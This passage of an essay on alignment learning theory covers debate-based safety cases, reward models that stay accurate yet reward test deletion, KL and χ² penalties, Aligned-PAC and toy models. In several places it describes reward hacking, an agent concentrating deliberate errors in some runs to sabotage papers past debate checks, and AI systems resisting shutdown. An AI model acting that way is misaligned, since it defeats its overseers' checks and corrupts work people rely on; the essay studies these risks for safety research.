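The fourth claim depends on low stakes. Buhl and colleagues assume that every error is as harmful as it could be, and argue that sabotaging a paper would take several bad actions in one run. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, the error rate is 1 in 1,000 and sabotage takes ten bad actions. If errors are independent, the chance of ten or more errors in one run is about one in nine million.

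Buhl and colleagues call this step straightforward, but it is less so if the agent chooses its errors. An agent that takes ten bad actions in one run and none in the next nine also has an error rate of 1 in 1,000, yet it sabotages a tenth of its papers. The agent does not have to coordinate between runs, since each copy could decide at random whether to cheat. Retraining would discourage the errors that the debates detect, but the dangerous errors are the ones they miss. As a further check, the company would put each finished paper through several debates and use it only if it passed all of them.

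The sketch is the first in its field to use theory about training, rather than test results, as its central evidence. Buhl and colleagues admit that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases in general for tending to justify a finished system, whereas safety-critical industries use safety cases to reduce hazards throughout a system's life. The debate sketch is somewhat less open to this criticism than most, since it specifies how to train the system and how to keep training it.

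Buhl and colleagues have only tentative ideas for high-stakes settings. One is to run the debates on candidate actions before the agent acts. Another is to find situations in which a model would misbehave and train on them in advance. UK AISI's agenda also suggests averaging over many outputs instead of relying on one.

AISI's learning theory agenda still lists these problems as open:

- keeping the error rate at its target level after deployment
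- limiting what a system can do in the cases where it still errs
- adapting online training to candidate actions, so that it helps when one error could be disastrous
- letting a system decline unsafe or uncertain questions, while its overseer still learns as much as possible and total regret stays bounded
- finding an algorithm with sublinear regret when the environment contains traps and the truth lies outside the learner's hypotheses

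Theorists have so far mostly treated the two difficulties in the last problem separately. Kosoy's delegating agent deals with traps, and infra-Bayesianism deals with incomplete hypotheses.

Christiano's distinction has thus become part of how a government institute organizes its research. The distinction still falls short of grade 4 (vocabulary), which requires experiments that pose the problem in the theory's form. Researchers from the institute's Alignment Team and Timaeus, an alignment theory start-up, formed a nonprofit in 2026 that may produce more work. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, reported its launch under the name Sequent, and it is now called Resolution. It thinks the AI companies' experiments are unlikely to give confidence before someone trains a superintelligent system. It plans a mix of theoretical and experimental projects, "all of which could fail".

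### Accurate reward models that lead to bad policies

Christiano's argument and the debate sketch both need a reward signal that stays accurate while a system optimizes it, which a PAC guarantee for a reward model does not provide. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri and colleagues study how a reward model with low average error can still yield a bad policy once training optimizes for it.

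For example, suppose a programming assistant has three possible responses when a test fails:

| Response | Share of the data | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the bug | 60% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Report that it cannot find the bug | 39.9% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Delete the test | 0.1% | 0 | 1 |

The reward model is exactly right on 99.9% of the data. Its average error is 0.001, and its scores correlate at 0.994 with the true reward. But the policy with the highest learned reward always deletes the test and earns a true reward of 0. A policy that imitates the data would earn 0.66.

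New samples from the same source would confirm that the reward model is accurate. But even if the outside world stays the same, optimization changes which responses the assistant gives, so the reward model has to score a different mix of responses from the one developers tested it on.

A low enough average error would prevent this. If every response makes up at least a share m of the data and the average error is e, the errors on any two responses add up to at most e/m. The policy with the highest learned reward is therefore at most e/m worse than the best policy. In the example, e/m is 1, which guarantees nothing, and limiting the loss to 0.1 would require an average error of 0.0001. A language model has so many possible responses, most of them extremely rare, that no realistic error is low enough. This fits the experiments on over-optimization, in which true reward rises and then falls.

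In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) ask how far a policy can safely move from the data. They define a reasonable proxy as one that correlates with the true reward under the base policy, and reward hacking as ending up with less true reward than the base policy. In one of their simulations, self-driving cars had to improve traffic, with average speed as the proxy. Speed is a good proxy under ordinary driving, but the optimized cars blocked the on-ramps, which kept highway traffic fast while the cars behind them waited.

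If r is the correlation and each gain is in standard deviations, they prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

The χ² divergence is another measure of how far a policy has moved. It is the average ratio of each action's new probability to its old one, taken under the new policy, minus 1. For an assistant that always fixes the bug, χ² is 0.67, and the theorem guarantees that the true reward rises by at least 0.22; it actually rises by 0.24. For one that always deletes the test, χ² is 999, and the true reward falls by 0.66, which the theorem allows.

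KL divergence is much less sensitive to rare actions than χ² divergence. For a policy that always deletes a test, the KL divergence is 6.9 nats if one in a thousand responses in the data does the same, and 13.8 nats if only one in a million does. χ² rises from about a thousand to about a million. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore recommend a χ² penalty. For agents, they recommend comparing the situations that policies reach as well as the actions they take. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, giving slightly less insulin at each step looked like a small change in actions but led to dangerous blood sugar levels.

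The table shows the median true reward over five runs for this simulation and for a language model:

| Training | Diabetes treatment (thousands) | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| Proxy reward, KL penalty on actions | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Proxy reward, χ² penalty on situations and actions | −47.6 | 16.94 |

The theory's advice made a big difference in diabetes treatment. For the language model, which gave single answers, the advantage over the KL penalty was smaller than the variation between runs. Each result also uses the best penalty strength, which nobody could identify without knowing the true reward. The results are decent support for the theory, but that support comes mostly from simulations that fit its assumptions.

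The existence of a bad policy does not mean that training will find it. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse policy gradient training, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models. In their simplest setting, the score that determines a response's probability changes at a rate equal to

probability of the response × (its reward − the current average reward)

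In the programming example, this rate is initially about 400 times higher for fixing the bug than for deleting the test. The assistant therefore learns to fix bugs first, and a short training run might never reach the flaw. Shang and colleagues prove that errors on sufficiently rare answers have little effect on training of limited length, but the threshold for "sufficiently rare" becomes exponentially stricter as training gets longer.

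They also show that some errors help, since scoring a mediocre answer too low can keep training from getting stuck on it. When they trained four small language models with 13 reward models each, a reward model's accuracy poorly predicted how much the language model improved. The correlation stayed below 0.4 even when the accuracy measure ignored errors they expected to be harmless. Low average error is therefore neither sufficient nor always necessary for a good policy.

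### Aligned-PAC: learning from a sample of requirements

Designers could use many scores if any single one leaves gaps. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) propose a version of PAC learning in which the learner generalizes across requirements as well as across examples. In their self-driving example, a car that learns by imitating people will roll through stop signs, as many people do. A model that predicts ordinary driving slightly better can also have a better average score than a safer model, because hazards are too rare to affect the average much.

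In Aligned-PAC, each requirement, called a proxy, has its own measure of loss, source of examples and maximum acceptable loss. For a driving model, one proxy might measure imitation in normal traffic, and another might measure collisions only in hazardous situations. The model gets no credit for exceeding a requirement, so smooth driving on open roads cannot make up for hitting pedestrians. Each requirement resembles the limit on average cost in constrained reinforcement learning.

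The new element is that the requirements themselves come from a probability distribution. The learner trains on a sample of them and should then meet most of the others. Proxy complexity is the number of requirements it must train on to do this, just as sample complexity is the number of examples it needs.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove how much testing a finished model needs. With losses between 0 and 1, a tester could draw 922 new requirements and check each on 139 examples, or about 128,000 examples in total, regardless of the model's size. If the model exceeds the acceptable loss by more than 0.05 on over 1% of all requirements, it has at most a 1% chance of passing every check. A good model may still fail by chance if its loss on a requirement is close to the acceptable loss.

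That margin of 0.05 is far too large for collisions. With a margin of 0.0001, the theorem requires about 35 million examples per requirement, although a sharper analysis of rare events could reduce that number. Rare failures are also possible because each requirement limits only an average loss, and because the 1% of requirements that the model may violate could include the most important ones.

Their main theorem about training concerns an algorithm called proxy-boosting:

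1. Give all the training requirements equal weight.
2. Train a model to minimize the weighted average loss.
3. Test it on new examples, and increase the weight of requirements on which it does badly relative to their limits.
4. Repeat the training and testing many times, then pick one of the resulting models at random for each use.

The theorem assumes that some single model meets almost every requirement with room to spare, and that each training run comes close to the best possible weighted loss. With high probability, choosing randomly among the trained models then gives an acceptable average loss on every training requirement. With 1,000 requirements and an effective margin of 0.1, about 37,000 rounds are enough for 99% confidence. Each round trains a model, so the procedure is impractical for a large network. The guarantee covers only the average over the models, so some of them may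 violate a requirement badly.

The theorem also does not cover requirements outside the training sample, which were the reason for the framework. If there are only 1,000 candidate models and the learner can measure their losses exactly, the papaya calculation still applies, and 1,152 requirements are enough for 99% confidence that any model that meets them all also meets 99% of the rest. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave the proxy complexity of learning for neural networks as an open question.

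The most important assumption is that the distribution of requirements represents what people want. If the distribution contains nothing about ambulances, no number of samples will reveal that a car blocks them. A thousand near-identical requirements would also add little. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI system could generate requirements and look for missing ones, but note that it might overlook the same things as the learner.

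Aligned-PAC dates from October 2026 and reports no experiments. It is at grade 5 (no trace in practice) for now, but even without the missing theorem, developers could try the paper's advice to keep some requirements out of training and test on them later.

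## What separates the informative models from the rest

The eight cases differ widely in how much they tell anyone about real systems:

| Case | Key assumption | Main result | Test on neural networks | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizers | The base policy is rarely harmful | No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely | Small games and simulated robots | 4 |
| KL penalty | The base policy behaves like people the designers trust | A formula for the best policy, and proofs that a small KL divergence allows bad behaviour | Language models and reward models | 1 for DPO, 2 for the penalty, partial 3 for the failure of imitation |
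| Best-of-N | The proxy is accurate on average for the base policy's answers | True reward can rise and then fall as N grows | Language models and simulated robots | 2 for the method, modest 3 for the decline, 4 for pessimistic selection |
| Bayesian agents that need agreement | The truth is on the agent's list of hypotheses | The imitator never acts in a way its mentor would not, and asks less and less often | None for the exact method | 2 for deferring when models disagree, 5 for the minimum rule |
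| Asking for help | A mentor's answer also works in similar situations | Total regret and the rate of asking both approach zero | Stand-ins only, in games and language-model agents | 2 for the option to ask, 5 for the guarantee |
| Constrained learning | The learner can observe harm as a cost | An adjustable penalty keeps average cost near a limit | Simulated robots and small language models | 1 for Safe RLHF, in research models |
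| Infra-Bayesianism | At least one partial hypothesis is true | Regret of order √T against the reward that hypothesis guarantees | None | 5 |
| PAC guarantees | Later requests come from the same source as the samples | Average error is probably small | Reward models and the policies trained on them | Modest 3 for accurate reward models that mislead, 5 for Aligned-PAC |

The 3 in the last row is for work by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, whose predictions held up well in simulations but less clearly on a language model. Eight cases are too few for statistics, and several share authors and assumptions, but they are enough to test some tempting explanations of why some models were more informative than others.

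### Impossibility results and guarantees

Negative results should carry over better than guarantees. If no learner can do well in every environment of some set, then no learner can do well in every environment of a larger set that contains it, because the hard environments are still there. A guarantee that holds for a set of environments also holds for any smaller set within it, but may fail in a larger one. In the two-door problem, where one door leads to a trap, adding more doors, other agents and faulty cameras cannot make the learner's choice any safer. But the pessimistic imitator's guarantee can fail if the mentor follows a policy that is not on the imitator's list.

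Cohen and colleagues' argument about the KL penalty is stronger because an optimizer could exploit even their ideal imitator, which had far more computing power than any real one. Real imitators are worse, so one would expect them to have the same weakness. The agents based on Mixtral exploited this weakness by falling silent.

A problem that is unsolvable in a toy model may be solvable in practice, because real problems usually have structure that the model leaves out. For example, a choice between two doors is no longer a dilemma if one has a warning sign that the agent can read. Impossibility proofs also tend to construct a single bad case without showing that such cases are common. Kwa and colleagues proved that a KL penalty can achieve nothing when reward errors have heavy tails, but the reward models they measured mostly seemed to have light-tailed errors.

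The most dependable result is a guarantee that caps how much best-of-N can raise an answer's probability. It holds exactly for every language model because the proof assumes only that all N answers come from the base policy. How little a result assumes seems to matter more than whether it is positive or negative.

### Quantities that engineers can measure

A theorem is easier to test if engineers already measure the quantities in it. The developer chooses N, and training software estimates KL divergence. Gao and colleagues could therefore plot true reward against KL divergence, and Cohen and colleagues could limit their agents to 10 or 20 nats of it. The pessimistic imitator's safety depends instead on the initial weight of the true hypothesis. Christiano and Cohen could only guess at that weight, and their guesses were opposite.

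A measurable quantity can still be the wrong one to watch. The average KL divergence per token looks harmless when an agent uses most of its KL budget in the first few turns of a long conversation. The rate of asking for help can also mislead. Claude Code's requests for approval become rarer because experienced users turn them off, so the decline doesn't show that it has learned what they would decide.

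A model can be informative even if some of its quantities can't be measured. Gao and colleagues had only a stand-in for the true reward, but their curves are still some of the best evidence about reward hacking.

### Objects that a network does not have

Several of the models include components that a trained network may not have, such as a weighted list of hypotheses or a reliable measure of how similar two situations are. A guarantee that depends on such a component can fail if the network lacks it. For example, the CoinRun agent probably did not represent the coin internally, so a familiarity test based on its internal representation could not have detected that the coin had moved.

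The argument that correctly predicted trouble with the KL penalty was about Solomonoff induction, which uses a list of all possible programs and cannot be run on any computer. The pessimistic imitator uses a similar list, and nobody has found a practical version of it. The argument against the KL penalty uses the list to show that the imitator gives some probability to things the mentor would never do, and Mixtral does that without a list. The pessimistic imitator has to look up each hypothesis's prediction and take the lowest, which a single network can't do because it has no list of hypotheses.

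This suggests that a model is more likely to apply if its argument depends only on a system's outputs. The comparison is not conclusive, because the argument that transferred was also the negative one. The caps for quantilizers and best-of-N are better evidence, since they are guarantees about output probabilities and hold for real language models. But depending only on outputs is not enough, because PAC guarantees also concern outputs and stop holding when users start to send different requests.

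### Conclusions that survive a change of assumptions

In 1966, the biologist Richard Levins recommended studying a problem with several models that simplify it in different ways. If they all lead to the same conclusion, that conclusion probably does not depend on any one simplification. The philosopher Michael Weisberg later turned this idea, known as robustness analysis, into a procedure. One step is to look for the structure that the models share, which presumably produces the result.

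The rise and fall of true reward does fairly well on this test. It appears in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's 2020 toy model, Gao and colleagues' measurements, and two 2025 theories that describe errors quite differently. It does not appear when the proxy's errors are independent of the true reward and both are normally distributed. That exception helps show what the other cases share, which is a proxy that goes wrong especially among the answers it scores highest.

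Other conclusions can fail when a model's assumptions change slightly. Quantilizers have the best guarantee if the proxy can overrate actions, but they can do arbitrarily badly if the proxy can also underrate actions without limit. The fast learner for robust bandits requires the possible outcomes to form a ball, and the problem becomes NP-hard if they form a simplex.

A fragile conclusion can be informative. The heavy-tail theorem gives opposite answers for heavy and light tails, so Kwa and colleagues knew to measure how heavy the tails were. And a robust conclusion can be wrong if all the models share a false assumption. Most of the theorems about mentors, by Cohen and Hutter, Kosoy, and Plaut and colleagues, assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a set that the learner already considers, so their agreement is no evidence about what happens when the policy is outside that set.

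### From the model to the world

Economists have the same problem with simple models. Sugden (2000) asks in *Credible Worlds* how they can learn anything about real markets from models that are plainly false. One of his examples is George Akerlof's 1970 model of the used-car market. In the model, each seller knows how good their own car is, buyers know only the average quality of the cars on sale, and any car is worth one and a half times as much to a buyer as to its owner.

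Suppose the price is $10,000. Only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. On average, these cars are worth $5,000 to their owners and therefore $7,500 to buyers, so nobody will pay $10,000. The same reasoning applies at every other price, so no cars are sold, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. If sellers know as little about the cars as buyers do, the cars do sell.

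Akerlof wanted to support a broad claim, roughly that bad products drive out good ones when sellers know more than buyers, and not the claim that used cars never sell. His proof does not cover the broad claim, because it also assumes, among other things, that there are only two types of trader and that nobody minds risk. If all these assumptions were added to the claim, it would no longer be about real markets. Sugden says of a similar case that such a statement is "not an empirical claim at all: it is a theorem".

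In his model of segregation, Thomas Schelling placed two kinds of coin on a grid and moved any coin with too few neighbours of its own kind, for example fewer than a third. The coins soon separated into sharply divided areas, although the rule did not require such sharp division. Sugden repeated this on a computer with various settings and is fairly confident that a grid of triangles or hexagons would give similar results. But he points out that such reasoning "remains in the world of models". It supports conclusions about other imaginary cities, and extending them to real cities requires further support.

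Sugden thinks this step is an inductive inference, like generalizing from some cities to others, and that it is stronger when the model describes a world that could have been real. Hoyningen-Huene, in *Sugden on Economic Models*, notes that the inference rests on "some significant similarity between these two worlds". The difficulty for alignment is deciding which similarities are significant. A language model that answers one question resembles a bandit fairly closely, but one that works for hours on somebody's computer does not.

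Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016), in *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, distinguish models that are part of a well-confirmed theory from models that stand alone. A model of the Sun and a single planet omits most of the solar system, but it is part of Newtonian mechanics, which also covers the missing planets. Such a model can explain how something actually happens. Schelling's model is not part of any comparable theory. Reutlinger and colleagues argue that some models like it are best read as explaining only how something could happen. Even that may claim too much, since *Is credibility a guide to possibility?* challenges the idea that a believable model is good evidence of what is possible.

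Best-of-N is similar to the solar system example because probability theory describes repeated sampling exactly. No theory of neural network training is nearly as well confirmed as Newtonian mechanics, so models of Bayesian imitators and robust bandits have no comparable theory to support them. At best, they show how a failure or a safe behaviour could arise.

A more modest defence of such models is that they are "conceptual exploration", which helps people develop theories that explain things later. Sugden considers this view in *Credible worlds, capacities and mechanisms*. He prefers the idea of credible worlds but accepts that many modellers see their own work as exploration. Exploration seems to be the fairest description of infra-Bayesianism so far.

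### A better criterion

Sugden also breaks explanations of this kind into premises. The first is that some cause produces some result in the model. The second is that the cause operates in the real world, and the third is that the result occurs there. Together, these give us some reason to believe that the cause produces the result in the real world too. A prediction works the same way, except that nobody has seen the result yet.

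The premise that the cause operates in the real world separates the models better than any of the four explanations:

| Model | Cause or condition that produces the result | Does it hold in real systems? |
|---|---|---|
| Over-optimization of a proxy | The proxy errs most among its highest-scoring answers | Yes, for many reward models |
| KL penalty with an imitator | The imitator gives some probability to things the person would never do | Almost certainly for Mixtral |
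| KL penalty with heavy-tailed errors | Extreme errors in the reward are fairly common | Apparently not in the two reward models tested |
| Asking a mentor | Situations that look similar to the agent need similar actions | Not in CoinRun |
| Pessimistic imitator | The true hypothesis is on the list | Nobody knows how to check |
| Robust bandit | A partial hypothesis in the learner's set is true | Nobody has tried it on a network |

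The informative models are those in the first four rows. Each model's conclusion depends mainly on one cause or condition, which researchers can look for in a real system without checking the rest of the model. Learning that it is absent is also informative, as it was for heavy tails. Measurable quantities make the check easier, and conclusions about outputs are useful because outputs are easy to observe. Robustness analysis helps identify which cause or condition is worth checking.

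This criterion fits the eight cases partly because it came from them, so it needs a test on new ones. Hanneke and colleagues provide a possible test in their recent theory of choosing among sampled answers. One of their examples is equivalent to choosing a safe drug dose when every dose is safe up to some limit, which varies unpredictably between patients. For a new patient, a model proposes the highest safe dose and the next one up. If either dose is safe, the lower one must be, so a rule that compares the two and picks the lower always succeeds. But a filter trained in advance to mark each dose as safe or unsafe does little better than chance, because it has no information about this patient's limit.

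Researchers could easily look for this failure in real systems that use pass-or-fail filters. Measuring the theory's central quantity, the alignment dimension, for all the reward functions a large network can represent would be much harder. If the criterion is right, researchers will run experiments on the weakness of filters before they run any on the alignment dimension.

### Starting from guarantees or from algorithms

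Researchers disagree about which kind of model to build. Kosoy begins with a property that would make a system safe, then looks for an algorithm that provably has it. The first version of a scheme may assume a great deal, as long as it keeps some of the core difficulty, and later versions assume less. One early scheme needed a user whose most likely action was always the best one. The delegating agent needs only a mentor who sometimes takes the best action and never enters a trap. A third scheme, from 2021, allows for a person who might cause a disaster.

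In the third scheme, a person works on a project and regularly estimates how likely it is to succeed or fail over the coming hours. The system learns to predict what the person would do next and how promising the project would then look to them. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the person will cause a disaster in the next hour. The system draws five plans from its prediction of the person's behaviour and follows the one it expects to look best to them afterwards. As with best-of-N, this raises the risk to at most 5%, if the predictions are accurate. The system takes over only if the expected benefit outweighs the added risk. The person's estimates of near-term danger have to be reliable, but the person does not have to be perfectly safe.

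Kosoy's best argument for this approach is that it doesn't require guessing how future systems will work. Any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm must eventually achieve low regret, averaged over some natural distribution of environments, so whatever theorists prove about low-regret learners will apply to it. Kosoy thinks that deep reinforcement learning algorithms already achieve this, and that theorists have yet to find out for which distribution and how quickly the regret falls.

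Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who mostly studies brain-like AI, would rather start from the algorithms that people are likely to build. Byrnes objects that schemes like Kosoy's hide the difficult part in the assumption that the system predicts well. If someone is about to write down a new idea, a system that foresees the consequences better than they do must already have had the idea. Byrnes doubts that a learner can get that far by adjusting the weights on a list of hypotheses. It probably has to search actively for useful thoughts, as people do, and such a system may develop its own goals and try to stop people from switching it off.

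Byrnes also points out that if some kind of learning algorithm does badly without a particular safeguard, no theorem can guarantee low regret for all algorithms of that kind. A correct theorem has to include the safeguard as a condition. Existing regret proofs don't cover deception or a system's control over its own off switch. Byrnes expects that proofs about highly capable systems, if they are possible, will have to cover such things at length.

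The logic is sound, but it doesn't show that capable learners need such a safeguard. So far, Byrnes's approach has had more influence on practice. DPO and the analysis of best-of-N started from methods that engineers already used. Quantilizers and infra-Bayesianism started from a desired guarantee, and nobody uses them to train language models. This comparison is a little unfair, because a theory about an existing method is much easier to test, and Kosoy is aiming at systems that don't exist yet. SquareCB, the bandit algorithm in several commercial products, is a clear counterexample from outside safety, since it came out of an attempt to prove a regret bound. Starting from likely algorithms is also risky, because people may build different ones.

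A forum exchange about whether learning theory will ever apply to real systems ended in partial agreement. The sceptic complained that existing theory does not explain why neural networks generalize. A network that learns to recognize handwritten digits can also memorize the same images with random labels, but then it learns nothing that applies to new images. The difference must come from the data, so a theory has to assume something about the world, which theorists seemed reluctant to do.

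The defender replied that infra-Bayesianism does assume that partial descriptions of the world can be accurate enough to be useful, even if nobody can describe all of it. This would be false in a universe where people had to track every particle to predict anything. The sceptic found the assumption reasonable and accepted that the theory might eventually help, but didn't see much progress yet. Since then, researchers have used the theory to develop a fast learning algorithm for one narrow problem, but they still haven't tested it on a neural network.

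The defender's strongest point was that alignment theory has to provide theorems that fit into an argument for the safety of some system, but doesn't have to explain why large networks work so well. However, the defender did not promise that such a system could compete with neural networks, and developers are unlikely to use one that can't.

### How ideas reach practice

Even an informative model has no influence if engineers never hear of it, and theorists and engineers rarely cite each other. The KL penalty and pessimistic selection both reached language models through papers that don't mention quantilizers. Descriptions of problems seem to spread more widely than proofs. In August 2026, for example, Hanneke and colleagues opened their paper by citing *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* on unintended behaviour, but did not discuss Taylor's or Kosoy's theorems.

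Researchers also carry ideas from one project to the next. When theoretical predictions were tested on neural networks, the same researchers had often done both the mathematics and the experiment, as in the work of Cohen, Kwa, Huang, Laidlaw and their colleagues. Dario Amodei worked on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, on the KL penalty for language models and on the benchmark paper behind Safety Gym. Citations are therefore an unreliable guide to influence, because people who already know an idea may use it without citing anyone. Safe RLHF is an exception, because its developers had not worked on Safety Gym and took the method and its name from the published literature.

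Public funding may bring the two groups closer together. AISI's agenda cites Kosoy's work repeatedly but asks for guarantees about "agents that can actually run on frontier-scale hardware" rather than about Solomonoff inductors. One problem it poses is to find a set of hypotheses, weighted toward simpler ones, for which a computer can work out both the best plan and its regret in polynomial time. It suggests password-guessing games as the standard test for learners that must cope with both traps and incomplete hypotheses.

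Other requests connect a mathematical quantity to a measurement on a real network. For example, Kosoy has studied a version of online learning in which the learner may give several answers at once. This version has its own measure of complexity, similar to the Littlestone dimension. AISI asks whether this measure predicts how well a deep network resists jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its safeguards) better than the Littlestone dimension does. It also asks whether theorists can split the updates in a training run into those that raise the true reward and those that raise only the proxy.

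The agenda describes most existing explanations of why models fail on unfamiliar inputs as "post-hoc stories" and calls for quantitative theories that could have predicted the failures. It therefore asks for the simplest toy settings in which a given failure is the most likely outcome of training. A toy model of that kind would give researchers a specific cause to look for, which the less informative models did not.

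### When proofs become cheap

AI systems are making theorems much easier to prove. Kosoy and Pathak got their best regret bound from GPT-6 Astra. Hanneke and colleagues wrote the first version of their paper themselves, then used GPT-5.6 Sol to correct it, improve the bounds and simplify the proofs. Theorists can also have software check their proofs, which removes most doubts about the reasoning. Neither kind of help shows that a model resembles a real system.

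*Counterfactual Regret for Reflective Agents with Lean-Verified Guarantees* (2026) is a good example. Li, Xu and colleagues study language-model agents that learn from feedback by saving new procedures for later use, while the model's weights stay fixed. They prove that, under certain conditions, such an agent's average regret shrinks towards zero. Regret is measured against other complete ways of running the agent, each with the experiences it would have had and the procedures it would have saved. The proof checker Lean has verified all thirteen main results.

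In one of Li and colleagues' worked examples, an agent faces ten types of task in turn. For each type, it first does ten tasks with a default method that always fails, and after each task it writes a candidate program that has a 50% chance of being correct. It tests each candidate on ten random inputs, each 0 or 1. A faulty program passes only if all ten are 0, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance of happening. The agent then uses the latest program that passed for the next 1,000 tasks. Their bound implies at most about 120 failures on average in 10,100 tasks, including the 100 from the default method.

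That guarantee depends heavily on the assumed 50% chance. If the agent wrote a correct program only once in a thousand attempts, it would fail about 99% of tasks of that type, because none of its ten candidates would be correct. Lean cannot determine how often a real language model succeeds. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limit: "Applications must establish their contracts". They use "contracts" to mean the conditions that the theorems assume.

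As proofs become easier to produce, more of the difficulty lies in choosing what to prove. The main open problems that Hanneke and colleagues list are largely about which setting to study: whether the training data should contain several labelled answers per prompt or only one, whether the learner should choose among the base policy's answers or write its own, and how to state that the base policy is reasonably good when the data consist of people's preferences between two answers. An AI system may soon be able to prove theorems in each of these settings, but someone still has to study how developers train real language models to find out which setting is most like that training.

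Faster proofs could make this choice easier, though. Robustness analysis used to be slow, because each change to a model's assumptions might require months of new mathematics. Kosoy and Pathak examined only a few variations of their bandit problem. With AI systems doing most of the mathematics, theorists could try hundreds of variations and find out which assumptions the conclusion depends on. Experimenters would then know which ones to test on a neural network.
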